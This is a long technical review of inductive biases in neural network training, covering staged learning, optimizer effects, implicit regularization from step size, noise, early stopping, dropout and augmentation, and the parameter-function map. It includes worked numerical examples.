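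Rawal and DeWeese, whose theory gives the length of the first plateau in deeper networks, also show that a network can learn more than one feature during a single sudden drop in loss. When its weights are near zero, a network of smooth units is almost linear, and a linear function with one output can grow in only one direction. If the target is tanh(x1) + ½·tanh(x2), with independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, the network's responses to x1 and x2 grow together in a ratio of 2 to 1.

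In deep ReLU networks, the fastest direction of escape from zero weights is biased towards low rank in the later layers. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that in this direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, so at layer 16 it is at least twice any other.

A network's internal features need not become more complex as the function it computes does. A few units can represent a known parity of k out of D bits. But Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) prove in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that finding an unknown parity from gradients with errors of size τ can require on the order of D^(k−1)·τ² distinct features at the start. For 3 out of 100 bits and τ = 0.1, that is about 100 features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

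### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest statistics of text are unigram frequencies, or how often each token occurs. Bigram frequencies are how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs, and n-gram frequencies extend this to sequences of n tokens. Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies correspond exactly to the statistics used for images. For example, if one input is 1 when the first token is "the" and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 when the second token is "dog" and 0 otherwise, the average of their product is the frequency of "the dog".

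They tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on random text generated from unigram or bigram frequencies. The loss on this text fell for the first 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. It reached its first low point earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The rise fits the image results, since a model that relies on longer contexts makes poor predictions when the context is meaningless.

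The second fall did not occur in the image classifiers. Belrose and colleagues attribute it to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from earlier in the same text. By step 1,000, the largest model's predictions had begun to improve as it read further into each unigram sequence. The same improvement began on bigram sequences after step 8,000. This evidence is correlational, and in smaller models the loss rose again late in training.

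In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) correlated the probabilities that models gave to words in natural sentences with n-gram probabilities from the training data. They did this for n-grams up to length five, across more than 1,400 training checkpoints. The correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models.

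The order was the same in transformers, Mamba and RWKV. After step 80, predictions correlated at 0.93 or more across these architectures and across random seeds. That comparison used models of 130 to 169 million parameters trained for only 4,000 steps. The evidence from larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, comes only from transformers.

Different language models also acquire skills in a fairly consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine models from four families on 91 small tasks. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, and learned multistep arithmetic late. They usually learned tasks that combine two operations, such as forming a gerund and capitalizing it, after learning the separate operations. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81.

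This agreement appeared when "acquired" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but not when it meant reaching a given fraction of the model's own best accuracy. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are hard for all the models rather than a shared order of development.

A large language model may learn in stages even though its overall loss usually falls smoothly. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden improvements on particular kinds of examples that were hidden by a smooth average.

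### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, which it learns to do by predicting the noise added to real images. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the model removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that it did better on real images, while its loss on the Gaussian samples levelled off instead of rising as the classifiers' loss did.

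Bardone and colleagues also analyse a one-unit denoiser whose d-dimensional inputs have two special directions. The inputs have higher variance than usual along the first. Along the second, they have the usual variance but a non-Gaussian distribution, which only fourth-order statistics reveal. Finding the first direction requires on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors, while finding the second requires at least about d³. For d = 100, that is roughly 100 versus 1,000,000 examples. But if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, the second also requires only about d examples, because learning the first direction helps the denoiser find the second, as learning the first term of a staircase function helps with the next.

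### Simple or merely frequent

A competing explanation is that networks first learn whatever is most frequent in the data, and simple patterns come first only because they are frequent. For example, unigram frequencies help predict every token in a text, while any particular 5-gram is rare. Similarly, the time a linear network takes to learn a component depends on the component's strength in the data, so it learns components of equal strength together rather than in stages.

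Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because networks still learn simple patterns first in some tasks where the complex ones are just as common. Every product in a staircase function has the same weight and contributes to every example, yet networks learn the short products first. In the experiment by Rahaman and colleagues, the network learned the slow waves first even when the fast ones were stronger. The question is more open for language models, because short n-grams are both simpler and more frequent than long ones, and the n-gram studies don't separate the two properties.

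### Losing the order with Muon

The order also depends on the optimizer. Muon roughly equalizes the singular values of each update, so strong components grow at about the same rate as weak ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealized version of Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, each layer's singular values grow at rate 1, so every component of the product grows as t² until it reaches its target strength s at t = √s. A component of strength 1 is complete at t = 1 and one of strength 3 at t ≈ 1.7, so the weaker component finishes first, whereas under gradient flow the stronger one appears first.

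Dragutinović and colleagues found that spectral gradient descent generalized worse than SGD on a task with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network has to turn each number into a fixed vector. All sources share a hidden layer, but training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. Both methods fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network worked on the 35 unseen pairings. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the smallest the task allows, while the spectral network's shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

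They report similar results for attention. In linear attention, spectral gradient descent learns all heads at once. A two-layer transformer trained with Muon failed to extrapolate to related new data, while one trained with SGD succeeded.

Learning simple patterns first can also be a disadvantage. *Data Distribution as a Lever* argues that a model that stays at a saddle point too long may finish training before it learns complex features. Models trained with Muon avoid such delays and learn rare features sooner.

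*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) bases its argument on a simplified attention model that learns the components of the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

Whether SGD or Muon does better can depend on the data. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to MNIST digits at a position that indicated the label, then tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached the higher peak accuracy because it learned the stronger feature, the digit, first. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger feature and Muon reached the higher peak accuracy. Finding when to stop training to get this peak accuracy requires test images without the pixel.

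### Curricula for people and networks

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the order of learning in people and networks. In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort eight pictures of bugs, which differed in three two-valued features, into "good" and "bad". One feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. For each person, Rubruck and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden units and small starting weights on the same 240 trials that person saw.

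When rule-following bugs and exceptions were mixed throughout, both people and networks learned the rule first. In the first 48 trials, people classified only 44 percent of the exceptions correctly, which is below chance because the rule misclassifies them. Every network also dipped below chance on the exceptions.

The rule covers 75 percent of the bugs, so its early success might seem to reflect frequency alone. But if the features are coded as +1 or −1, with x1 as the rule's feature and the exceptions at x2 = x3 = 1, the label is

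½·x1 − ½·x1·x2 − ½·x1·x3 − ½·x1·x2·x3.

Each of the four products, taken with its sign, predicts the label correctly for 75 percent of the bugs. The three longer products get both exceptions right, while x1 gets them wrong. Below-chance accuracy on the exceptions therefore suggests a preference for the single feature x1 over the equally accurate longer products.

Rubruck and colleagues also varied the order of the examples while keeping the total number of each bug the same. The table shows the share of learners who followed the rule and its exceptions in the final test.

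| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become more common | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mixture | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions become less common | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The networks match people partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, noise level and rate of random responses to fit human accuracy. But introducing exceptions gradually helped the networks learn them in 34 of 35 combinations of learning rate and noise level. Part of the benefit remained after all the networks trained on an extra block with the same mixture of trials, so it doesn't come only from having seen more exceptions recently.

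Rubruck and colleagues propose that early training on the rule compresses the network's features, so the network responds little to the inputs that identify exceptions, and that a gradual curriculum reverses this. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features. The gradual curriculum then helped people with exceptions more if they had practised the one-feature rule. In networks, it raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after the one-feature rule and by 1.8 after the two-feature rule. When the researchers froze the hidden layer and trained only the output weights, the curriculum still helped, but the type of practice no longer affected how much it helped.

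## Step size, noise, early stopping and other training choices

Many of the results so far describe gradient flow on the full training loss. In practice, training takes finite steps on small batches, often stops early, and uses techniques such as dropout and data augmentation. Many of these choices act roughly like a penalty added to the loss, and the form of the penalty shows which solutions each choice favours.

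### Finite steps as a penalty on the gradient

Gradient flow changes direction continuously as the gradient changes, while a gradient descent step keeps its initial direction for its whole length. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derive a modified loss that accounts for the difference:

1. Gradient flow on L for a time η moves the weights by −η∇L + (η²/2)·H∇L, up to terms of order η³. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L.
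2. A gradient descent step moves the weights by −η∇L only. To match it, the flow needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)·H∇L.
3. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so the extra velocity equals −(η/4)·∇‖∇L‖².

Gradient descent with step size η therefore follows, to second order, gradient flow on

L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖².

For the loss L = aθ²/2, one gradient descent step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. Gradient flow over a time η multiplies θ by e^(−ηa) on the original loss and by e^(−ηa(1 + ηa/2)) on the modified loss.

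| ηa | Gradient descent | Plain flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.8 | −0.800 | 0.165 | 0.033 |
| 2.1 | −1.100 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

The modified flow is accurate for small ηa, but it fails completely once gradient descent starts to overshoot the minimum.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every interpolating solution still minimizes the modified loss. The penalty can change which solution training reaches only by changing the path. In the two-weight linear example, it does not change the end point because its gradient is also a multiple of (1, 2). In the model with output u·v, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product, the penalty is (η/4)·g²·(u² + v²). It pulls both weights toward zero and shrinks u² − v² by a fraction η²g² per step, which removes the dependence on initialization.

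Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with various widths and step sizes. Among the networks that fitted the training data exactly, those trained with larger steps tended to have smaller gradients around the solution and higher test accuracy. Other effects of large steps could also explain this correlation. To test the penalty more directly, they added it explicitly to the training loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) applies the same kind of expansion to Adam and RMSProp, a related optimizer without momentum.

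### Mini-batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend the calculation to SGD. They assume that each epoch uses every example once, in m batches with losses L_1, ..., L_m. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the weights after one epoch lie close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4)·‖∇L‖² + (η/4m)·Σ_k ‖∇L_k − ∇L‖².

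The last term penalizes differences between batch gradients. If two batches have gradients of 3 and −3, the full gradient is zero and full-batch descent has no penalty, but SGD has a penalty of 9η/4. For small batches of size B, this term is roughly proportional to η/B, so doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves it roughly unchanged. In experiments with batches that were not too large, doubling both also left test accuracy roughly unchanged.

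Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32. Test accuracy was highest at a step size of 2⁻⁶, which is 16 times the step size that gave the highest training accuracy. When they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, the same step size was best for both. This suggests that the penalty accounts for much of the benefit of large steps.

A second test separated the effect of the penalty from that of the noise by taking n steps on each batch, each 1/n of the usual length. This leaves the noise about the same but divides the penalty by n. With n = 16, the best test accuracy after 400 epochs fell from 93.5 to 88.8 percent.

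The proof requires m·η, the number of batches per epoch times the step size, to be small. In the first experiment, m was about 1,560, and m·η was about 24 at the best step size. The theorem therefore does not cover this experiment, and the agreement there is an empirical finding.

### Label noise

With squared error, every batch gradient is zero at an interpolating solution, so SGD stops moving. Label noise keeps it moving: at each step, the trainer randomly adds +σ or −σ to every target before computing the gradient.

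Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, characterize which interpolating solutions remain stable under this noise. They are the local minima, among interpolating solutions, of

Σ_n ‖∇f(θ; x_n)‖²,

where f is the network's output and the gradient is with respect to the weights. Training first fits the data and then slowly lowers this sum while continuing to fit them.

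For the model u·v with input 1 and target 1, the sum is u² + v². The solutions (4, ¼) and (1, 1) both fit, but the sum is about 16 for the first and 2 for the second, so label noise slowly moves the weights from the first toward the second. With step size η = 0.01 and noise level σ = 1, the noise shrinks u² − v² by only about one part in 10,000 per step.

Both solutions compute the same function, but label noise can also change which function is learned. For the diagonal network with w_i = u_i² − v_i², trained on the single example with input (1, 2) and target 5, the smallest possible value of the sum for a given w is 4|w1| + 16|w2|, which is 20 at (5, 0) and 40 at (0, 2.5). Label noise therefore favours (5, 0), while training from a tiny initialization leads to (0, 2.5). Both are sparse but use different inputs. If all inputs have the same mean square, the penalty is proportional to the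 ℓ1 norm.

In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021), Damian, Ma and Lee extend the theory from small movements near one solution to long training runs. They prove that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of L + (ησ²/B)·R, where each Hessian eigenvalue h contributes −ln(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to R. For small ηh this contribution is about h/4, so R is about a quarter of the sum of the eigenvalues, which at an interpolating solution is proportional to the sum in Blanc and colleagues' analysis. Large steps put extra weight on large eigenvalues. The contribution is 1.05 times h/4 at ηh = 0.2 and 2.6 times h/4 at ηh = 1.8.

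The theorem requires the network to be smooth and training to start near zero loss. A stationary point also may not be the best solution. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary batch noise. Damian and colleagues construct an example where SGD with this noise cycles forever, which no fixed penalty can describe.

In their experiments, training of a ResNet-18 started from two solutions that had 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 but test accuracies of only 76 and 48 percent. Training with randomly flipped labels raised the first to the test accuracy of ordinary SGD and the second to within 1 percentage point of it. Test accuracy rose as the sum of the Hessian eigenvalues fell. This correlation does not show that flatness itself improves accuracy, and two sets of weights can differ greatly in flatness but compute the same function, as (4, ¼) and (1, 1) do.

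### Large steps and the edge of stability

In the last row of the table for L = aθ²/2, gradient descent diverges because each step multiplies θ by −1.1. It diverges whenever the curvature a exceeds 2/η. For a network, the quantity corresponding to a is the sharpness S, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Classical theory, which Min and colleagues review, guarantees that the loss falls at every step only if the curvature stays below 2/η.

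Networks usually violate this condition. In full-batch training, the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then fluctuates around that value, while the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Why the sharpness rises is still unexplained.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the average path of these oscillations. Suppose the weights are at w + x·d, where w is their recent average and d is the direction of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

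∇L(w) + x·S·d + ½x²·∇S(w).

As x alternates in sign, the middle term averages out. The last term doesn't, because x² is never negative, so oscillation lowers the sharpness. The average path, or central flow, is therefore

dw/dt = −η·[∇L + ½σ²·∇S],

where σ² is now the average of x². It takes the one value that keeps S from rising above 2/η, and it is zero while S is below that level. A more general version handles several unstable directions at once.

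Step size sets the speed of training and also confines the average path to weights with sharpness of at most 2/η. In the model u·v with target 1, the sharpness at a solution is u² + v². With η = 0.2 the limit is 10, so training can settle at (3, ⅓) but not at (4, ¼). Started from (4, 0.26), gradient descent oscillates more and more widely, and the loss rises from 0.0008 to about 17. After eight steps it lands near (0.64, 1.33), then converges to about (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is 2.4. Full-batch descent stops there because the solution is already stable, whereas label noise would keep moving the weights toward (1, 1).

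Cohen and colleagues compared the central flow with real training on six architectures, including a vision transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network). The central flow stayed close to gradient descent for thousands of steps and predicted the size of the oscillations. On a convolutional network, gradient flow on Barrett and Dherin's modified loss was slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow before training reached the edge of stability, but both drifted far from the true path afterward.

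The derivation is informal, and an earlier proof covers only one unstable direction under extra conditions. The approximation is less accurate with very large steps and large loss spikes, and often with cross-entropy loss. The tests used smooth activation functions, full-batch training and small datasets, such as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They show where training takes the weights but don't test whether low sharpness improves generalization.

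### Training without batch noise

If batch noise helps by acting as a penalty, an explicit penalty should be able to replace it. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. Untuned full-batch gradient descent trained and generalized poorly. With more steps, gradient clipping (a cap on the length of the gradient) and explicit regularization that included a gradient penalty, it reached 95.68 percent test accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Accuracy was still over 95 percent without random data augmentation, the remaining source of randomness in the batches.

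Batch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization on this task. But the experiment doesn't establish that the gradient penalty works the way the modified loss suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that an explicit penalty also lowers the sharpness at which gradient descent becomes unstable. With η = 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01·‖∇L‖², this limit falls from 200 to about 78, and in their experiment the sharpness levelled off there. The improvement could come from this lower limit. The same objection may apply to the explicit penalties tested by Barrett and Dherin and by Smith and colleagues.

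### Early stopping

In linear regression, early stopping closely resembles ridge regression. With the loss ½‖Xw − y‖², we can split the least-norm solution into components along the singular directions of the data matrix X. Gradient flow from zero learns a component with squared singular value s at a rate proportional to s, and by time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of it. Ridge regression with penalty ½λ‖w‖² recovers a fraction s/(s + λ) of the same component. The table compares these fractions for t = 10 and λ = 1/t.

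| Squared singular value | Early stopping | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Early stopping and ridge regression both learn strong components and mostly leave out weak ones. When the ridge penalty λ equals 1/t, where t is the training time, early stopping learns at least as large a fraction of each component as ridge regression does, and at most 30 percent more.

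A quadratic penalty can reproduce early stopping exactly if its strength differs between components. Setting the two fractions equal gives λ = s/(e^(st) − 1). At t = 10, this is about 0.00005 for the strong component and 0.095 for the weak one. Rudoler and colleagues recovered this kind of penalty from early-stopped models.

The calculation also holds for a network in the lazy regime, with the eigenvalues of the NTK in place of s, but not when the features change. In matrix factorization, for example, early stopping acts more like a limit on rank than like a ridge penalty. For deep networks in general, the evidence that early stopping favours simple functions comes from observing what these networks learn first.

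### Dropout

Dropout can switch off inputs as well as hidden units. Suppose it keeps each input with probability p and divides the kept ones by p, so that their average is unchanged. For a linear model, the expected squared error on one example is then

(w·x − y)² + ((1 − p)/p)·Σ_i w_i²·x_i².

The second term is the variance that dropout adds to the prediction. It is a ridge penalty that scales each squared weight in proportion to the mean square of its input.

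For the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, setting p = ½ gives the penalty w1² + 4·w2². The penalized loss is smallest at about (w1, w2) = (1.67, 0.83), whereas the ridge penalty w1² + w2² gave (0.83, 1.67). Dropout spreads the prediction equally over the two inputs, each contributing 1.67. Its predictions, unlike those of ridge regression, don't depend on the units of the inputs.

Applying dropout to the hidden units of a factorized model favours low rank. Suppose W = Σ_j a_j·b_jᵀ, with r hidden units and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The penalty is then ((1 − p)/p)·Σ_j ‖a_j‖²·‖b_j‖². The product ‖a_j‖·‖b_j‖ is the nuclear norm of unit j's contribution, and these norms add up to at least the nuclear norm of W. For a given W, the penalty is smallest when every unit contributes equally, and if r is at least the rank of W it then equals

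((1 − p)/p)·(nuclear norm of W)²/r.

If the target has singular values 3 and 1, with p = ½ and r = 2, the product at the minimum has singular values 2 and 0. It has rank one, but both hidden units remain in use, each contributing half of the product.

These formulas are exact for the expected loss of linear and factorized models. The calculation fails for nonlinear layers, because their average output is no longer the output for the average input. Rudoler and colleagues' results on MNIST showed that a plain ridge penalty explains only a small part of what dropout does in deep networks.

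### Normalization layers

Because batch normalization rescales each unit's input using its spread over the batch, multiplying the weights θ just before it by c leaves the loss unchanged. In symbols, L(cθ) = L(θ), apart from a small constant that implementations add for stability. Two facts follow from differentiating this equation:

- The gradient is at right angles to θ, because moving along θ doesn't change the loss.
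- Making the weights c times longer divides the gradient by c.

Only the direction of θ affects the function. A small step rotates θ by about η·g/‖θ‖², where g is the length of the gradient for weights of length 1. The effective step size is therefore η/‖θ‖². The largest starting scale in Das and colleagues' grid was 25 times the smallest, so its initial effective step size was 625 times smaller. Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization, which rescales across units instead of across examples, reduced the accuracy gap under plain SGD but didn't remove it.

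By Pythagoras's theorem, each gradient step adds η²g²/‖θ‖² to the squared length of the weights, which lowers the effective step size as training proceeds. The sharpness also falls in proportion to 1/‖θ‖², so a network that becomes unstable can become stable again as its weights grow. This weakens the pressure toward directions with low curvature.

Weight decay counteracts the growth. If it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step and g stays roughly constant, the length settles where growth and decay balance, and each step rotates the weights by about √(2ηλ). For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. In these layers, weight decay keeps the effective step size from vanishing, which preserves the biases that come from finite steps and noise. It doesn't favour functions with a small norm, because changing the length of the weights doesn't change the function.

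The relations between length and step size follow from scale invariance at any depth, but the equilibrium assumes steady gradients. How normalization changes the final function is still an empirical question. The central-flow theory doesn't settle it, because Cohen and colleagues found that batch normalization often made their approximation fail, and they used group normalization in their ResNets instead.

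### Data augmentation

Augmentation trains on altered copies of the examples. In the simplest case, it adds independent noise of variance s² to every input. For small noise, a second-order expansion gives an expected squared error of about

(f(x) − y)² + s²·‖∇ₓf‖² + s²·(f(x) − y)·Δf,

where ∇ₓf is the gradient with respect to the input and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives. Once the network nearly fits the data, the last term is close to zero, leaving a penalty on steep changes in the output. For the wave sin(2πkz), the average of this penalty grows as k², so noise favours low frequencies. For a linear model, the formula is exact and the penalty is s²‖w‖². Noise of variance 1 in the two-weight example therefore gives the same solution as ridge regression, (0.83, 1.67).

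Other augmentations change some directions in input space more than others. Changing an image's brightness, for instance, moves all its pixels together. If the altered copies of x have mean x and covariance C(x), the expected squared error of a linear model is exactly

(w·x − y)² + wᵀ·C(x)·w.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, one of them has variance v in the data, and augmentation adds an average variance c to it, independently of the other inputs. With plenty of data, the model then learns a fraction v/(v + c) of that input's true weight.

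| Kind of direction | Data variance v | Added variance c | Fraction learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, altered by augmentation | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Weak, left alone | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Weak, with uniform noise | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Uniform noise suppresses the weakest directions, as ridge regression does. A targeted augmentation can instead suppress a strong direction and leave a weak one intact. Dropout on inputs adds noise in proportion to each input's variance v, so it shrinks every weight to the same fraction p, the probability of keeping an input.

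Suppressing a direction helps if the label doesn't depend on it and hurts if it does. Random rotation, for example, would remove information needed to tell a 6 from a 9. With many image augmentations, such as cropping and flipping, the mean μ(x) of the augmented copies also differs from the original image x, so the model fits w·μ(x) to the target instead of w·x. This can bias the predictions for unaltered images.

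The linear formula also applies to lazy networks, with the network's gradient features in place of the raw inputs. In the rich regime, augmentation also changes which features the network learns, and no comparable formula describes the result.

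## Description length and the parameter-function map

Step size, noise and stopping time all affect which solution training reaches, but a bias toward simplicity may also exist before training starts. Some functions take up far more of the space of possible weights than others, so a network with randomly chosen weights is likely to compute one of them.

### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings usually give the same function. P(f) is the probability that the network computes f when its weights are drawn at random from a given distribution, such as the one used to initialize training.

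A single unit with two input bits, coded as 0 or 1, shows how P(f) can vary. The unit outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 > 0 and 0 otherwise. Its weights are independent draws from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| both negative | none | 1/4 |
| both positive | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1/4 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1/8 |
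| w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | (1, 0) | 1/8 |

Swapping the two inputs in the last two rows gives two more functions, each with probability 1/8. The unit can't compute the other ten of the 16 functions of two bits.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity bound

A function of 7 bits has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones, listing the outputs in a fixed order, describes it completely. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that prints this string. A constant function has a very short program, but most functions don't. There are fewer than 2^100 programs shorter than 100 bits, so at most about one in 270 million of the 2^128 strings has such a program. Changing the programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant.

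No algorithm can compute K(f) for every string, so researchers often replace it with Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure comes from data compression and counts how many new patterns appear as one scans the string. It can miss regularities such as those in the binary digits of π, which a short program can print but in which a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds almost no repetition.

The simplicity bound relates complexity to probability:

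P(f) ≤ 2^(−(aK(f) + b)),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, took it from earlier work on general input-output maps. For true Kolmogorov complexity, the reasoning has three steps:

1. A program that contains a description of the architecture and the weight distribution can work out P(f) for every function.
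2. It can then give shorter codes to more probable functions, using about log2(1/P(f)) bits for f.
3. The program and the code together describe f, so K(f) is at most about log2(1/P(f)) + c, where c is the length of the program. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c).

A function with probability 1/1,000 therefore has a description of about 10 bits plus c, which is informative only if the architecture has a short description.

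Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out several limits of the bound in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*. The rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity when K(f) is large. The bound also doesn't show that a network has any bias, since a map that gave all 2^128 functions equal probability would satisfy it. Finally, it requires probable functions to be simple but allows simple functions to be improbable.

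Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) in a network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output. They drew between 10 million and 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and changing the weight distribution made little difference.

They report that P(f) varies over about 39 orders of magnitude, but they extrapolated this figure from a sample of 10 billion, which can directly show a range of at most ten orders. Over the observed range, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. The extrapolation assumes that this formula holds for all 2^128 functions.

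### An argument with three premises

The parameter-function map could explain why trained networks generalize if three premises hold:

- Random weights favour simple functions.
- Gradient descent selects among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to P(f).
- The true rules in real tasks are simple in the same sense.

Valle Pérez and colleagues connect these premises to a guarantee on new data. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples, and let ε be the average error of a function drawn in proportion to P(f) from those that fit. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

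−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two classes, and δ is 0.05. If the probability P(S) that random weights fit the labels is e^(−1000), the error is at most 9.6 percent. If they fit no more often than coin flips would, P(S) is 2^(−10000) and the bound is 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The bound can therefore be useful even when random weights are extremely unlikely to fit the labels, provided they are much more likely to do so than coin flips. The theorem covers random sampling, so applying it to a trained network requires the second premise.

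### Random weights and simple functions

Mingard and colleagues consider a single unit with n input bits and no bias term, where t is the number of inputs for which the unit outputs 1. They prove that if changing the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^(−n). The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each of the 2^n ways to choose their signs gives a different t. In the two-bit example, each value from 0 to 3 has probability ¼.

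With 7-bit inputs, the function that always outputs 0 has probability 1/128, while the seven functions that output 1 for a single input share another 1/128. Many more functions output 1 for about 64 of the 128 inputs, so each gets a much smaller share on average. In the infinite-width limit, adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias towards functions that give the same output for most inputs.

Lopsidedness is only one kind of simplicity, and a bias toward it doesn't help when the classes are equally common. In samples of functions with the same t, the more probable functions often had lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, but the strength of this further bias depended on the weight distribution.

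Mingard and colleagues also cite a proof by De Palma and colleagues (2018) that infinitely wide random networks are biased towards functions whose output tends to stay the same when the input changes. Parity should therefore be rare in such networks, despite its short description.

The bias also depends on the activation function and the scale of the weights. A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous, so the scale of its weights doesn't affect the predicted class. In a deep tanh network, large weights make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, sampled ten-layer tanh networks and found that the preference for simple functions weakened as they raised the standard deviation of the weights, σ, from 1 to 8. *Neural Redshift* found that random networks produce functions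 of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but depends on components such as the activation function.

### Gradient descent as approximate sampling

In the two-weight linear example, the second premise holds exactly if the starting weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance. Gradient descent sets the component along (1, 2) to the value that fits the data and leaves the component along (2, −1) at its random starting value. Drawing random weights and keeping only those on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5 gives the same distribution, because the two components are independent. This argument requires a linear model, so it doesn't show whether the premise holds for networks that learn features.

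*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared two probabilities in real networks. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that training from random weights produces the function f, given that the trained network fits the training set S. P_B(f|S) is the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit S. If f fits S, P_B(f|S) equals P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f and P(S) is the probability that they fit S.

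Their main test used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10^30 functions. For P_SGD, they trained the network a million times, stopping each run when the network first fitted every training image. Random guessing would never fit 10,000 images, so for P_B they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width.

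SGD and the Gaussian process found 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70 percent of the probability under SGD and 99.96 percent under the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under each method. Average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. The two methods' probabilities also correlated well for convolutional and recurrent networks, other datasets, and optimizers such as Adam.

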